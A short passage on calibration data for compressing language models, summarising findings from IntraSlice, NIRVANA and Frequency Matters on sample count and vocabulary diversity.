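More calibration data of the same kind helps only up to a point. *IntraSlice* (2026), a successor to SliceGPT, found that perplexity improved steadily with the number of calibration samples but levelled off at around 1,024. *NIRVANA* (2025) found that more examples don't necessarily improve compression and that how well the text reads may not matter much. *Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) got better results by choosing text with a varied vocabulary than by sampling at random. A varied vocabulary is a reasonable default for general text, but the data still needs examples of any specific skill, language or type of input that the model must be able to handle.
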